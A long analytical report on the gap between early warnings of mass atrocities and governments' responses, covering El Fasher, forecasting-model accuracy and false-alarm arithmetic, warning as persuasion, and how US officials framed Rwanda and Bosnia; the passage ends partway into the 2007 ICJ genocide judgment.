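# The warning-response gap in conflict and atrocity early warning

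## Atrocity early warning and the gap between warning and response

Atrocity early warning means alerting people in authority to likely large-scale violence against civilians while they can still act. Specialists call such violence "mass atrocity" when it is deliberate, a term that covers genocide, crimes against humanity, ethnic cleansing and grave war crimes. Governments, the United Nations and private organisations have built warning systems since the early 1990s, and these systems have often warned of killings that nobody then prevented. The warning-response gap means that action after a warning is absent, late or inadequate. *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* (Woocher, 2008) reported that specialists already accepted the gap as the central problem in preventing conflict.

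### What a warning contains and where it goes

In Woocher's scheme for early warning, the analyst first estimates how large a risk is and when it will peak, then works out who threatens whom and how events might unfold, and finally gets that analysis to someone who can act on it. Woocher finds the common comparison to an alarm bell unhelpful because a bell conveys so little information.

The case of El Fasher, a city in the Darfur region of western Sudan, shows how detailed a warning can be. Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of British MPs, Raymond (2026) describes what his Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University concluded in July 2023 from satellite images of burned settlements and other data. The lab concluded that the RSF would try to encircle El Fasher, that the army units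 there would not stop it, and that the RSF would then kill Fur and Zaghawa people in the city and in three named camps for displaced people. It also concluded that the RSF could not attack until the dry season, when its pickup trucks could use the roads again. That left about four months to respond.

This is Raymond's own account, written afterwards from the lab's internal records, but the later warnings are public. The lab published its first independent report on the danger on 16 April 2024 and issued nearly 70 in all. El Fasher fell in October 2025 after a siege of about eighteen months. The UN human rights office concluded that at least 6,000 people died in the first six days, while Raymond's lab thinks 60,000 may have died in October and November. A UN fact-finding mission found indications of genocide, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds 'Hallmarks of Genocide' in Darfur* (2026)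 called the atrocities "wholly predictable".

The lab's message was a tactical warning that particular actors were preparing to commit particular violence within days, weeks or months. A structural warning identifies a country at raised risk over the next year or more, usually without specifying a date or perpetrator. Intelligence writers make a similar distinction between tactical and "strategic" warning.

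University laboratories have only recently begun to issue atrocity warnings. Embassies report on their host countries, and UN field missions send cables to headquarters. Intelligence agencies warn in secret. A Guardian investigation, which Digi24's *Masacrul din „Gropile iadului”* summarises in Romanian, traced other warnings about El Fasher to Western intelligence services and to an assessment inside the US State Department. Non-governmental organisations with staff on the ground also issue warnings.

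Warnings go to ministers and their officials, the UN Secretariat and the UN Security Council. Raymond says his team briefed British diplomats and officials, including senior staff of the foreign secretary, more than two dozen times. It also briefed Security Council members in private.

Several cases in this field depend on the relationship between the UN Secretariat and the Security Council. The Secretariat is the UN's permanent staff under the Secretary-General. It can gather information, brief governments and bring a threat to the Council's attention, but it has no army and cannot deploy troops on its own authority. The Security Council has fifteen member states, five of which hold a veto. It decides whether to establish a peacekeeping mission, and its resolution (the mandate) sets the mission's tasks and when its troops may use force. Chapter VI of the UN Charter covers the peaceful settlement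 of disputes, while Chapter VII allows the Council to impose measures, including military ones. Once a mandate exists, the Secretariat has to ask governments for soldiers, and governments may refuse.

A warning that reaches only the Secretariat must therefore also reach the Council before troops can move. In July 2023, British diplomats asked Raymond what might prevent a massacre. He proposed moving a rapid-reaction brigade from the UN mission in South Sudan under a new mandate, because recruiting new contingents would take too long, but he told the Council members that he did not expect them to do it.

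### No warning, no action, too little action

Failures of prevention all end in deaths, but they have different causes. Sometimes nobody warns. In other cases, someone warns but the recipient does nothing, or acts too late or too weakly to change the outcome.

Proctor's (2025) review of *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a 2024 book edited by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, describes the editors' distinction between two types of failure. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service fails to detect or communicate a threat. In a Type B failure, the service detects and communicates the threat, but policymakers do not act.

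KCSI's *Born to warn*, the editors' own essay, describes cases that fit each label. The Israeli failure before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 fits Type A. Israeli services had seen fighters train against replicas of Israeli installations and line the border with explosives, yet the head of military intelligence admitted that "we failed to warn". The American response early in the COVID-19 pandemic fits Type B, because leaders who mistrusted their intelligence services ignored reports of a deadly virus spreading in China.

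Sorting cases into successes and failures does not distinguish inaction from weak action. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to this two-way division and argues that writers on the warning-response gap rarely specify what a successful warning would be. She grades each case on its analysis, on how the warning moved through the organisation, and on the receptivity of decision-makers, meaning their readiness to notice, believe and consider acting on it. Late or limited action falls on the middle and lower steps of her five-step scale, which runs from full success to complete failure.

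Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which American intelligence foresaw in detail, shows how much the definition matters. Ikani counts the American warning as a success even though the invasion went ahead, because the Biden administration received and accepted it. The Cipher Brief's *Why correct intelligence often fails*, an opinion piece by a former US intelligence officer, treats the same events as a failure to turn warning into prevention, because governments imposed their heaviest sanctions and sent most of their lethal aid only after Russian troops had crossed the border. The two agree on most of the facts but differ on whether to judge a warning by whether policymakers accepted it or by what governments did with it.

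Grønning and Stenslie go further than Ikani, arguing in the KCSI essay that a warning also succeeds when it leads to a conscious and informed decision to take no countermeasures. That is a fair standard for an intelligence service, which cannot give orders to ministers. But it is an awkward one for atrocities, because warnings about El Fasher would count as successful even if a foreign minister read every report, weighed them and declined to act. The people who stood to die had no say in that decision, so this report defines the gap in terms of action.

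El Obeid, a city in Sudan's North Kordofan region, is a case where there was some action, but not enough. In June 2026 RSF forces were gathering there. Gavin (2026), in *Failure to Act in Sudan (Again)*, listed warnings from the US government, the UN human rights chief, the Secretary-General and a forum of aid organisations, and saw little sign that anyone would act on them. Outlook India's *How Sudan's Civil War Is Following A Deadly Pattern* reports that UN officials briefed the Security Council that month on the risk of a second El Fasher.

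There was some response. The British government's written answer of 17 November, in UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026), lists a coalition of states for atrocity prevention founded in February, an urgent debate on the siege of El Obeid at the UN Human Rights Council in July, the resulting inquiry, and several joint statements. This is the government's account of its own record, and most of the measures are investigations or condemnations. The answer does not mention a civilian protection mission or an arms embargo over the whole of Sudan instead of Darfur alone, both of which Human Rights Watch had asked for in February.

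### George and Holl's account

The best-known explanation of the gap comes from *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997), a report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York. George and Holl find no disagreement that preventive action has little chance without early warning, and they ask why leaders who do have warning so often stay passive.

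One explanation for the gap starts with how differently warners and leaders reason about time. Those who warn always prefer to act sooner, because early measures cost less and more of them are available. Leaders would rather put off a hard choice, because the crisis may pass by itself and the consequences of waiting come later, perhaps for somebody else.

The harm from postponing a response is easy to miss while it builds up. Ikani cites the idea that warnings reach a point of diminishing returns, after which there is no time to mobilise a defence, however convincing the warning. In Raymond's account, that point was the start of the dry season. Woocher's psychological explanation for letting that point pass is that people tend to risk a larger loss later rather than accept a certain loss now. He draws on general research on judgement, which makes this a plausible explanation of ministers'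 behaviour but does not test it directly.

George and Holl then give six reasons for passivity, and later evidence bears on all of them.

The first is that leaders see low stakes. Violence in a distant country may threaten hundreds of thousands of people there but barely affect the interests of the government receiving the warning. Gavin makes the same complaint about Sudan, where those who arm and fund the war live far from the suffering.

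A second reason is that the evidence is ambiguous. Before the killing starts, most signs of it also fit a less terrible future, and even good forecasting models make enough errors to leave policymakers uncertain. A third reason, which makes this worse, is that the theory for interpreting the signs is weak. An analyst may see militias recruiting and hate speech spreading but have no reliable account of when these lead to massacre. *Warning Without Response*, an essay by Monnier, Benett and colleagues for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, still finds that systems can detect the onset of violence without explaining its causes, which makes it hard to choose a remedy.

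Leaders also fear false alarms, meaning warnings of violence that would not have occurred even without preventive action. This is because, according to The Cipher Brief, an official who acts on a mistaken warning faces visible, personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a correct one is spread across predecessors, colleagues and the institution. False alarms also weaken trust in later warnings. According to Ikani, the faulty intelligence on Iraqi weapons two decades earlier was one reason the French and German governments doubted American warnings about Ukraine.

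The fifth reason, overload, has probably worsened since 1997. Monnier and colleagues count more than 60 armed conflicts in 2024, up by a third from ten years earlier, and argue that existing emergencies make governments less willing and less able to respond to places that are still only at risk.

The last reason is that governments fear open-ended involvement, since taking a first step may make them responsible for the outcome. Raymond himself told the Council that the brigade he proposed would need an air wing, field hospitals, casualty evacuation, telecommunications and a legal agreement with the Sudanese government, itself a party to the war. Nobody can know whether the brigade would have deterred the RSF, so calling El Fasher a missed opportunity is a counterfactual claim that needs its own argument.

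George and Holl considered warnings of atrocities abroad harder to act on than warnings of surprise attack, on which scholars had based most of their theory of warning. A government that hears of a coming massacre in another country has to decide whether to get involved before it can discuss how. If it expects an attack on its own territory, it already knows the matter concerns it, its analysts know fairly well what an armoured column near the border means, and it has an army whose job is to respond.

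The contrast is one of degree. Ikani recounts that before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli leaders had warning of an attack on their own country but hesitated to mobilise, partly because it would damage the economy and partly because it might prompt Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. It is therefore unsurprising that cost and doubt also delay governments whose own citizens are not in danger.

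### What has changed since 1997

Explanations for the gap have changed little. Monnier and colleagues blame demands for certainty, competing crises, low tolerance of risk and limited political will. In January 2026, three former US officials discussed that essay at a Stimson Center panel called *The Early Warning/Response Gap*, the old name for the problem. But recent writers give organisation more weight than it has in the six reasons. Monnier and colleagues point to ambiguous mandates and unclear triggers for response, and The Cipher Brief argues that no single office has the authority to turn a warning into preventive action.

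Monnier and colleagues describe a move from centralised forecasting tools for a small elite to public conflict databases, statistical models, regional systems in Africa and networks of local observers. Satellite imagery may matter most for tactical warning. In 1997 a few governments held most of the detailed satellite images, and the first commercial satellite with a resolution of about one metre did not reach orbit until 1999. A university team can now follow a siege village by village and publish what it sees. Raymond's lab turned down further State Department money in January 2024 so that it could do this work independently.

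This weakens one of George and Holl's reasons in some cases. Governments could hardly call the evidence on El Fasher equivocal by mid-2024, when farming communities had been burned and the city was under siege. But Monnier and colleagues note that current systems detect protest and violence better than the underlying grievances, and that they often come into use when a crisis is already imminent. Clearer evidence also doesn't make a deployment cheaper, and Raymond had told the Council in 2023 that this one would be complex and expensive.

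## What makes a warning accurate and persuasive

One explanation for the warning-response gap is that the warnings are flawed. They may be wrong so often that governments have reason to discount them, and even accurate ones may fail to convince anyone.

A warning can be right about place, time, perpetrator or scale and wrong about the rest. An analyst may name the right country but the wrong year, or foresee the attack on a town but not the massacre that follows. Raymond's lab specified the place, the attackers, their victims and the season when it warned about El Fasher. Statistical forecasts usually cover a whole country and don't identify the perpetrator.

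Forecasters also have to define the event before anyone can score their forecasts, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* explains. The museum runs the Early Warning Project with Dartmouth College. The project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) counts an event as a mass killing when armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians in their own country within a year for belonging to a particular group. This definition excludes a massacre of 900 people and an attack across a border, so a forecast of no mass killing can be correct in a year when hundreds die.

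### What the statistical systems forecast, and how well

The US government's State Failure Project, later renamed the Political Instability Task Force, tried to forecast political collapse from country statistics. By 1995 its models were right about two-thirds of the time. Schrodt and Gerner (1998), in *The Impact of Early Warning on Institutional Responses to Complex Humanitarian Crises*, note that this is close to the 64% that 171 foreign-policy experts scored in a 1972 test with different questions. The CIA concluded that country experts must continue to guide risk assessments, but it presented no evidence that experts did better than the models.

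The task force and the political scientist Barbara Harff also developed a model of genocide and "politicide", the mass killing of political opponents. According to the Early Warning Project's *Methodology*, the model's main risk factors are authoritarian rule, the political importance of the elite's ethnicity, an ideology that excludes part of the population, and little foreign trade. Until 2016, the project averaged this model's forecasts with those of two others.

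Since then the project has used a single model with more than thirty public measures for each country, including population, infant mortality, recent coup attempts and past mass killings. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of these measures into the probability that a new mass killing will begin within two calendar years. A penalty on the weights keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in past data too closely. The model does not identify causes. Population, for example, improves the forecast because large countries have had more mass killings, but this does not show that a large population causes them.

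The Early Warning Project's latest ranking, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, covers 2025 and 2026 and lists Burma, Chad and Sudan at the top, with India fourth. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* gives India's estimated risk as 7.5%, the highest for any country without a mass killing already under way. That estimate still leaves a chance of more than 92% that no mass killing will begin there.

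The percentage of correct forecasts is a poor measure of a model that predicts mass killings. New mass killings begin in about 1% of countries each year, so a forecaster who always predicted none would be right about 99% of the time. The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* describes a more useful test, in which analysts applied the 2020 model to every year since 1994 as if they had been forecasting at the time. Of the 33 mass killings that began in that period, 21 were in countries on the model's list of the 30 at highest risk. In three of the twelve misses, including Syria in 2011 and 2012, missing data prevented any forecast.

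The model also scored 0.85 on the AUROC, a standard measure of ranking. Given one case where a mass killing began and one where none did, the model assigns the first a higher risk about 85% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. But when the analysts flagged every country with a risk of 4% or more, they caught 71% of the mass killings and got about twenty false positives for each one they caught.

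These scores are mostly retrospective. Only three new mass killings began between the project's first forecast in 2015 and the 2020 test, two of them in top-30 countries. Three is far too few to judge how well the live forecasts perform.

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts conflict deaths up to three years ahead. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of ten in 2023. This is a fairly easy test, since long wars keep many of the same countries on the list. The headline forecasts count deaths in "state-based" conflict, where at least one side is a government. The underlying data record deliberate attacks on civilians separately, so a good score is only weak evidence that VIEWS can foresee massacres.

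Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that most models in an earlier contest to forecast changes in the number of deaths did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss the outbreak of war in places that had been peaceful, where an early warning would be most valuable.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example of overprediction from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares about 55 km wide, but only 7 squares had that many. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. One border over six months cannot show how common this error is, and the paper uses the example to compare VIEWS with a competing model that did better.

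Scoring these forecasts is difficult because 87% of country-months have no deaths at all. An average can also hide the danger. A forecast of 1.2 deaths may mean that one or two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked contestants for a full probability distribution and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score:

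CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and y is the number of deaths that occurred. The term in square brackets is 0 for values of x below y and 1 from y upwards, so the formula adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe.

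Forecasters can gain very little by mentioning an unlikely catastrophe. If there is a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths, a forecaster who reports those chances has an expected score of 1.188, where lower is better. A forecaster who predicts zero deaths has an expected score of 1.2, which is only about 1% worse.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly good model produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 165 countries each have a 1% chance of a new mass killing in a given year. The model flags 80% of the countries where one is about to begin, and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

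| Illustrative example: expected number of countries in one year | Mass killing begins | None begins | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1.32 | 32.67 | 33.99 |
| Not flagged | 0.33 | 130.68 | 131.01 |
| Total | 1.65 | 163.35 | 165.00 |

Mass killings occur in fewer than two of the countries, so catching 80% of them gives the model only about 1.3 true alarms. Wrongly flagging 20% of the other countries, which number more than 163, adds about 33 false alarms, so only about 4% of its flags come true. For half its flags to come true at the same success rate, the model could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of the other countries. The Early Warning Project similarly finds that, at a threshold that catches 80% of mass killings, more than 95% of its real model's positive forecasts are false.

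A flagged country in the example is still about fifteen times as likely to have a mass killing as an unflagged one. But a government that acted on the whole list would act in about 26 countries for every mass killing the list correctly predicted. That ratio may be reasonable for contingency planning or a closer look at embassy reporting, but it could not justify sending troops. The Early Warning Project therefore treats its ranking as a starting point for detailed country studies, such as those it has published on Uganda, Indonesia and Mali.

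Tactical warnings can be right more often because they cover places where violence is already more likely. Suppose analysts look only at places where armed groups are already surrounding civilians, and the chance of a massacre there is 20%. With the same 80% and 20% rates as before, half their alarms would come true. Structural forecasts are therefore most useful for deciding where to look for tactical evidence.

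The two kinds of warning also leave different amounts of time to respond. Schrodt and Gerner argue that most non-military organisations need at least three months to react, and that warnings more than a year ahead generally identify trends and hot spots instead of specific events. Raymond's lab gave about four months. The Early Warning Project's two-year forecasts allow less time than they appear to, because the project has to wait for its data. It used 2023 data for its 2024–25 assessment, which it published in December 2024, when half of the forecast period had already passed.

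A forecast that does not come true may still have been sound. The project's model put the risk of a new mass killing in Sierra Leone above 10% from 1994 to 2003, and as high as 25%, and none began. Even at its highest, though, that estimate meant that a new mass killing was less likely than not. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a similar case in north-eastern Nigeria, where forecasts for 2015 were too high after the army began an offensive against the armed group Boko Haram in February. The paper argues that the long-term danger there remained, so aid sent based on those forecasts might not have been wasted.

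### Cases chosen in hindsight

The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn from the best-known failures. Researchers who start from Rwanda or El Fasher and search backwards will find warnings. They would probably also find alarming reports from many flagged countries where no massacre followed, but those countries rarely get an inquiry. Researchers can use cases chosen because the killing took place to study what officials received and how they handled it, but not to judge how reliable such warnings usually are or whether it was unreasonable to doubt one at the time.

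Meyer, Otto and colleagues (2010), in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem*, argue that many judgements about missed prevention suffer from hindsight bias. They add that critics pay too little attention to the drawbacks of preventive action, which may replace one risk with another or use up money and troops needed elsewhere. It can also create moral hazard, for example if an armed group takes greater risks because it expects outsiders to rescue it.

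Officials can less easily argue that a warning stands out only in hindsight if the warning was tactical. They could not reasonably dismiss a report naming the town, the attackers and the likely victims as one entry on a list of thirty. A fair assessment would still need to count equally specific warnings of attacks that never happened, and researchers have much less reason to write about those.

### Warning as persuasion

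Even accurate information may never become a warning. Schrodt and Gerner cite an assessment of whether those able to prevent the Rwandan genocide had information from which they *might* have concluded that it was coming. It found that the relevant facts were available, including a UN file from January 1994, but that people had misinterpreted them.

In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) argue that the literature treats warning as unproblematic and overstates political will. They distinguish warnings from signs of violence, such as arms deliveries and hateful broadcasts. A warning requires somebody to tell a recipient what those signs mean, and its effect depends on who sends it, what it contains, and how and when it reaches the recipient.

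The 2010 article had already proposed treating warning as a process of persuasion. Policymakers have to notice a warning, accept it, give it priority over other business and respond to it, and persuasion can fail at any of these steps. Better prediction does little when officials already believe a warning but give other problems priority.

In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, the opening chapter of their book *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask why officials accept some warnings and ignore or disbelieve others. They compare cases and follow them over time, covering conflicts from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. In a later summary, *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) reports that writers on the subject tend to overestimate how many warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to persuade anyone. Many of the warnings he and his colleagues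 examined were vague or heavily hedged.

The most effective warners tended to have a good professional record and the personal trust of decision-makers. They knew what the decision-makers cared about, shared their broad political outlook and were willing to take professional risks. Mukesh Kapila, a senior UN official in Sudan, took such a risk when he warned about Darfur on BBC radio in 2004.

Experts rarely encounter warnings in their own field, whereas senior officials hear them constantly, usually along with a request for money, and learn to look for the self-interest behind them. Meyer therefore advises experts to state how likely the violence is, when it may come and on what scale, and to use evidence the recipient trusts, which in foreign policy often means secret intelligence from human sources. He also suggests explaining how the case resembles or differs from ones the recipient remembers.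 One of the most successful warnings his team found described the suffering but also pointed out that the government could lose votes because the conflict would matter to evangelical Christians.

Recommendations are harder to get right. Meyer thinks the best warnings include measures officials can take at once, but a proposal that looks politically impossible can damage the warner's credibility. Meyer and Otto advise organisations that cannot offer credible proposals to concentrate on high-quality reporting instead. By that standard Raymond's brigade proposal was risky, but without it he would have had no answer for the diplomats who had asked him what might work.

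The findings on effective warners warrant some caution. Leaders may listen to people who share their outlook because those people tend to recommend what the leaders already want to do. If so, the same warner would have less success with an unwelcome message, and copying the warner's style would not help much. Comparing more and less successful warnings can reveal these patterns, but it cannot easily separate the effect of the message from the effect of the recipient's existing beliefs.

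One objection is that this approach excuses the people who failed to act. A minister can always say that a warning was too vague or came from the wrong person, and the witnesses to a massacre end up sharing the blame for it. Meyer accepts that the main explanation may ultimately be that decision-makers cannot deal with uncomfortable advice, and he recommends being sceptical of any leader's reasons for not noticing or believing a warning. He also says leaders should set aside time for new threats, question experts who bring reassuring news, make clear who is responsible for acting, and protect the careers of staff who give warnings.

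This answers the moral objection well, because readers still have a duty to ask questions when a report is badly written. It does not settle how much difference better warnings would make. British officials heard specific warnings about El Fasher in person, so at least in that case poor communication cannot be the main reason for the gap between warning and response.

Casey Barrs of the Cuny Center, which studies how civilians protect themselves, raised a different objection when the 2010 article circulated on a practitioners' mailing list. He praised its account of persuasion but thought it tied warning too closely to preventing conflict and gave little attention to what local people can do for themselves. People in danger can use a warning to move their families, hide food or negotiate with an armed group, whether or not a foreign government acts. His centre had documented several hundred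 such measures. Barrs acknowledged that outside support for these measures can backfire and cause deaths, and that civilians also need convincing before they will prepare or leave.

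## How mass violence is described: civil war, ancient hatreds and the word genocide

A government that believes a warning still has to decide what kind of violence it faces, and that decision limits the responses it will consider. Officials may describe the killing of civilians as civil war or as the latest round of ancient hatreds, and they may avoid the word genocide. Critics argue that each of these choices makes inaction easier. Researchers can use declassified American papers on Rwanda to compare what officials said in public in 1994 with what they wrote to each other.

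### Civil war and ancient hatreds

"Civil war" suggests two sides fighting. Outsiders usually respond by arranging a ceasefire, bringing the parties to talks and sending impartial peacekeepers. That may work when two armies are fighting, but it does little for people whom one side is killing in their homes, since they command no troops and have nothing to concede in a negotiation.

Attributing violence to "ancient hatreds" implies that neighbours have always wanted to kill each other, so outsiders can only postpone the killing. It also implies that everyone shares the hatred, so no particular commander is responsible and there is nobody to deter or arrest.

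Officials can accurately describe a conflict as a civil war and still omit the attacks on civilians, because genocide often takes place during civil war. Article I of the 1948 Genocide Convention covers the crime "in time of peace or in time of war".

Both descriptions shaped the debate over Bosnia. After Bosnia left Yugoslavia in 1992, Bosnian Serb forces with money and weapons from Belgrade drove Muslims and Croats out of much of the country. Bill Clinton campaigned for president that year on using air strikes against the Serb camps, the journalist Samantha Power recalled in a PBS interview. But in March 1993 his secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told a television audience that the hatred among Bosnia's three groups was centuries old and "a problem from hell". In June the British prime minister, John Major, told parliament that the Soviet Union's collapse had removed the discipline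 that held down Yugoslavia's "ancient hatreds". The historian Noel Malcolm pointed out that Yugoslavia had been outside Soviet control since it broke with Moscow in 1948.

International policymakers treated the war as a contest between parties. The Security Council kept an arms embargo on the whole of the former Yugoslavia, which hurt the Bosnian government most because the Bosnian Serbs had inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment. The Council also sent peacekeepers, mainly to protect aid deliveries. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, which the Council had declared a safe area. In a 1999 report on the massacre, Secretary-General Kofi Annan blamed the UN's errors partly on a philosophy of impartiality that did not suit the conflict.

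Rwanda did have a civil war. The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of Tutsi exiles, had fought the Hutu-led government from 1990 until the two sides agreed at Arusha in August 1993 to share power. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the president's plane. Soldiers and militias began killing Tutsi and Hutu opponents within an hour, and the RPF went back to war. Joyce Leader, the deputy head of the US embassy, told colleagues in Washington that three kinds of killing were going on: war, political murder and genocide (Power, The Atlantic Monthly, 2001).

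American diplomacy mostly addressed the civil war. On 25 April, Donald Steinberg, who handled Africa at the National Security Council, complained that press stories made it look as if Washington was doing nothing. In *USG Actions on Rwanda*, Steinberg (1994) conceded that the American capacity to end the killing was "painfully limited" and listed what the government was doing. The first item was an American request that regional leaders in Tanzania and Uganda bring the Rwandan army and the RPF together for a ceasefire and a return to the Arusha process.

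Four days later a State Department official, Prudence Bushnell, challenged Colonel Théoneste Bagosora of Rwanda's defence ministry about the massacres. *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro, 2001) includes the declassified cable on their conversation, and Ferroggiaro's notes describe Bagosora as the coordinator of the genocide. Bagosora also called for a ceasefire. It would have suited him, because it would have halted the RPF advance that eventually ended the genocide. Unless the ceasefire's terms also stopped the massacres, the militias behind the government's lines could have continued them.

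The same idea also shaped the argument about troops. In a teleconference around 11 May, officials from the State Department and the National Security Council wanted their superiors to support a force that could fight to protect civilians. The Pentagon and the military's Joint Staff firmly opposed it. The Pentagon's note-taker called the proposal "a Chapter VII operation wearing Chapter VI sheep's clothing", meaning a combat mission passed off as ordinary peacekeeping. There was no ceasefire, which ordinary peacekeeping needed.

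The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued that Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide in Rwanda until about two weeks into the killing. His argument has some merit, since the US embassy closed on 10 April, the fighting obscured the massacres, and some press reports were confused. But before the end of April, officials had too much evidence to honestly mistake the genocide for a war. *The U.S. and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro 2004) cites a memo of 28 April in which the American mission to the UN acknowledged that most of the murdered civilians were Tutsi and that the RPF was not responsible for the atrocities. On 9 May the Defense Intelligence Agency reported an "organized parallel effort of genocide" by the army, alongside the war.

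Research on who kills, and why, has weakened the ancient-hatreds account. Long-standing hatred should produce frequent violence, but James Fearon and David Laitin estimated in 1996 that only about five in 10,000 potential cases of communal violence between African ethnic groups became actual ones. It should also produce willing fighters, but most of the reservists whom the Yugoslav army called up in Belgrade in 1991 failed to report. V. P. Gagnon, in *The Myth of Ethnic War* (2004), argues that leaders in Serbia and Croatia used violence to silence demands for reform at home, not because popular hatred pushed them into it.

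John Mueller went further in *The Banality of "Ethnic War"* (2000). He attributed most of the killing in Bosnia and Rwanda to small bands of thugs and suggested that as few as 2% of Hutu men and older boys could have carried out the genocide. This is probably too low. Scott Straus, in *The Order of Genocide* (2006), put the share at 14 to 17% of adult Hutu men, so many ordinary people took part. Most of the 210 confessed perpetrators he interviewed in Rwandan prisons described good relations with Tutsi neighbours before 1994. They gave fear of the RPF and pressure from other Hutu as their main reasons for joining in.

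Prisoners have a motive to play down their hatred, and leaders in both countries could draw on memories of earlier massacres. Still, this research suggests that the violence had identifiable organisers, whom outsiders can threaten, isolate or arrest. Intervention is still not easy, because wartime fear may be as hard to stop as old hatred.

### What Washington called the killing, April to June 1994

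The Genocide Convention defines genocide as any of five kinds of act, such as killing members of a group, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Whether mass killing qualifies depends on this intent rather than on the number of dead, and intent is usually the hardest element to establish while the killing is going on.

American intelligence reports were using the word genocide by 23 April 1994, according to Democracy Now!'s *Exposed*. But on 28 April the State Department's spokeswoman, Christine Shelly, declined to use it and told journalists that the term had many implications, according to Kwibuka's chronology entry *28 April 1994*. At the end of the month the United States also insisted on keeping the word out of a Security Council statement, according to FindLaw. The Council's statement described the crime in language close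 to the Genocide Convention's definition without naming it.

A Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May explains some of this caution. Officials from several parts of the department had met to discuss options on Rwanda, including a call for an international investigation of possible violations of the Genocide Convention. The paper's advice on that option was "Be Careful". The State Department's lawyers had worried the day before that a finding of genocide could commit the US government "to actually 'do something'".

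Domestic politics was also a consideration. According to Power's article in The Atlantic Monthly, Susan Rice of the National Security Council asked at a meeting in late April how using the word "genocide" and then doing nothing would affect the November congressional elections. Rice did not recall saying this, but told Power that it would have been "completely inappropriate" if she had.

By mid-May, the State Department's own specialists had established what was happening. In a draft legal analysis of 16 May, Joan Donoghue, later president of the International Court of Justice, found "little question" that genocidal acts had occurred and added that the analysis did not depend on an accurate death toll. Two days later, the department's intelligence bureau reported that systematic killing had begun within hours of the president's death and that most of the victims were Tutsi civilians. The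 bureau cited humanitarian agencies' estimates of 200,000 to 500,000 dead but thought the upper figure might be too high.

Four senior officials then asked Christopher for a decision. They told him that using the terms "genocide" or "acts of genocide" would not create a legal obligation, and that avoiding the label would damage American credibility. On 21 May he authorised American diplomats at a special session of the UN Commission on Human Rights to accept a resolution saying that "acts of genocide" or "genocide" had occurred. They were not allowed to agree that any particular massacre was genocide, or that all the killings were. Outside the session, officials could speak only of "acts of genocide".

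The distinction has little basis in the Convention, which defines the crime through acts committed with a certain intent, but it let officials acknowledge part of the evidence without stating a conclusion about the whole. At the special session in Geneva on 24 and 25 May, the American delegation acknowledged acts of genocide. Egypt's representative spoke of "an actual criminal genocide", according to the records of the UN Commission on Human Rights.

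At a press briefing on 10 June, the Reuters correspondent Alan Elsner asked Shelly what distinguished acts of genocide from genocide. She replied that some of the killings in Rwanda might not fit the legal definition. He then asked how many acts of genocide it takes to make genocide, and she said she was not in a position to answer.

According to Kwibuka's *10 June 1994*, *The New York Times* reported that morning that the administration had told its spokesmen to avoid the word "genocide" so that moral pressure to stop the killing would not grow. Christopher relented in Istanbul the same day, saying that if there was "any particular magic in calling it genocide", he had no hesitancy in doing so.

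No American intervention followed. The Security Council had approved a new force of 5,500 troops in mid-May, but, according to Ferroggiaro's notes in the 2001 collection, the troops were not all in place until September. The United States began substantial relief operations in late July, after the RPF had won the war.

### Whether the word creates a duty to act

The concern in the Pentagon paper was based on Article I of the Genocide Convention, in which the parties "undertake to prevent and to punish" genocide. The article does not specify what prevention requires or where the duty applies. Under Article VIII, any party may ask UN bodies to take action, but none is required to.

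American government lawyers read this narrowly. On 26 May 1994 Alan Kreczko, the National Security Council's legal adviser, told Steinberg in an email that a conclusion that genocide was occurring created no legal obligation to take particular action to stop it (Clinton Library, *Withdrawal/Redaction Sheet*). Human rights groups argued that a government that failed to act became an accomplice. Kreczko rejected that argument, but he expected a finding of genocide to increase the political pressure to act.

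Ten years later the State Department took the same position on Darfur. In their 25 June memo, *Genocide and Darfur*, Taft, Craner and colleagues (2004) advised that a finding of genocide would have "no immediate legal" consequences for the United States. They noted that the department had previously rejected readings of Article I that would oblige every party to prevent genocide outside its own territory.

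The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, gave a wider reading on 26 February 2007. Bosnia had sued Serbia over the killings of the 1990s. The court found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, though it had not committed the genocide itself. The judgment explains that duty in some detail.

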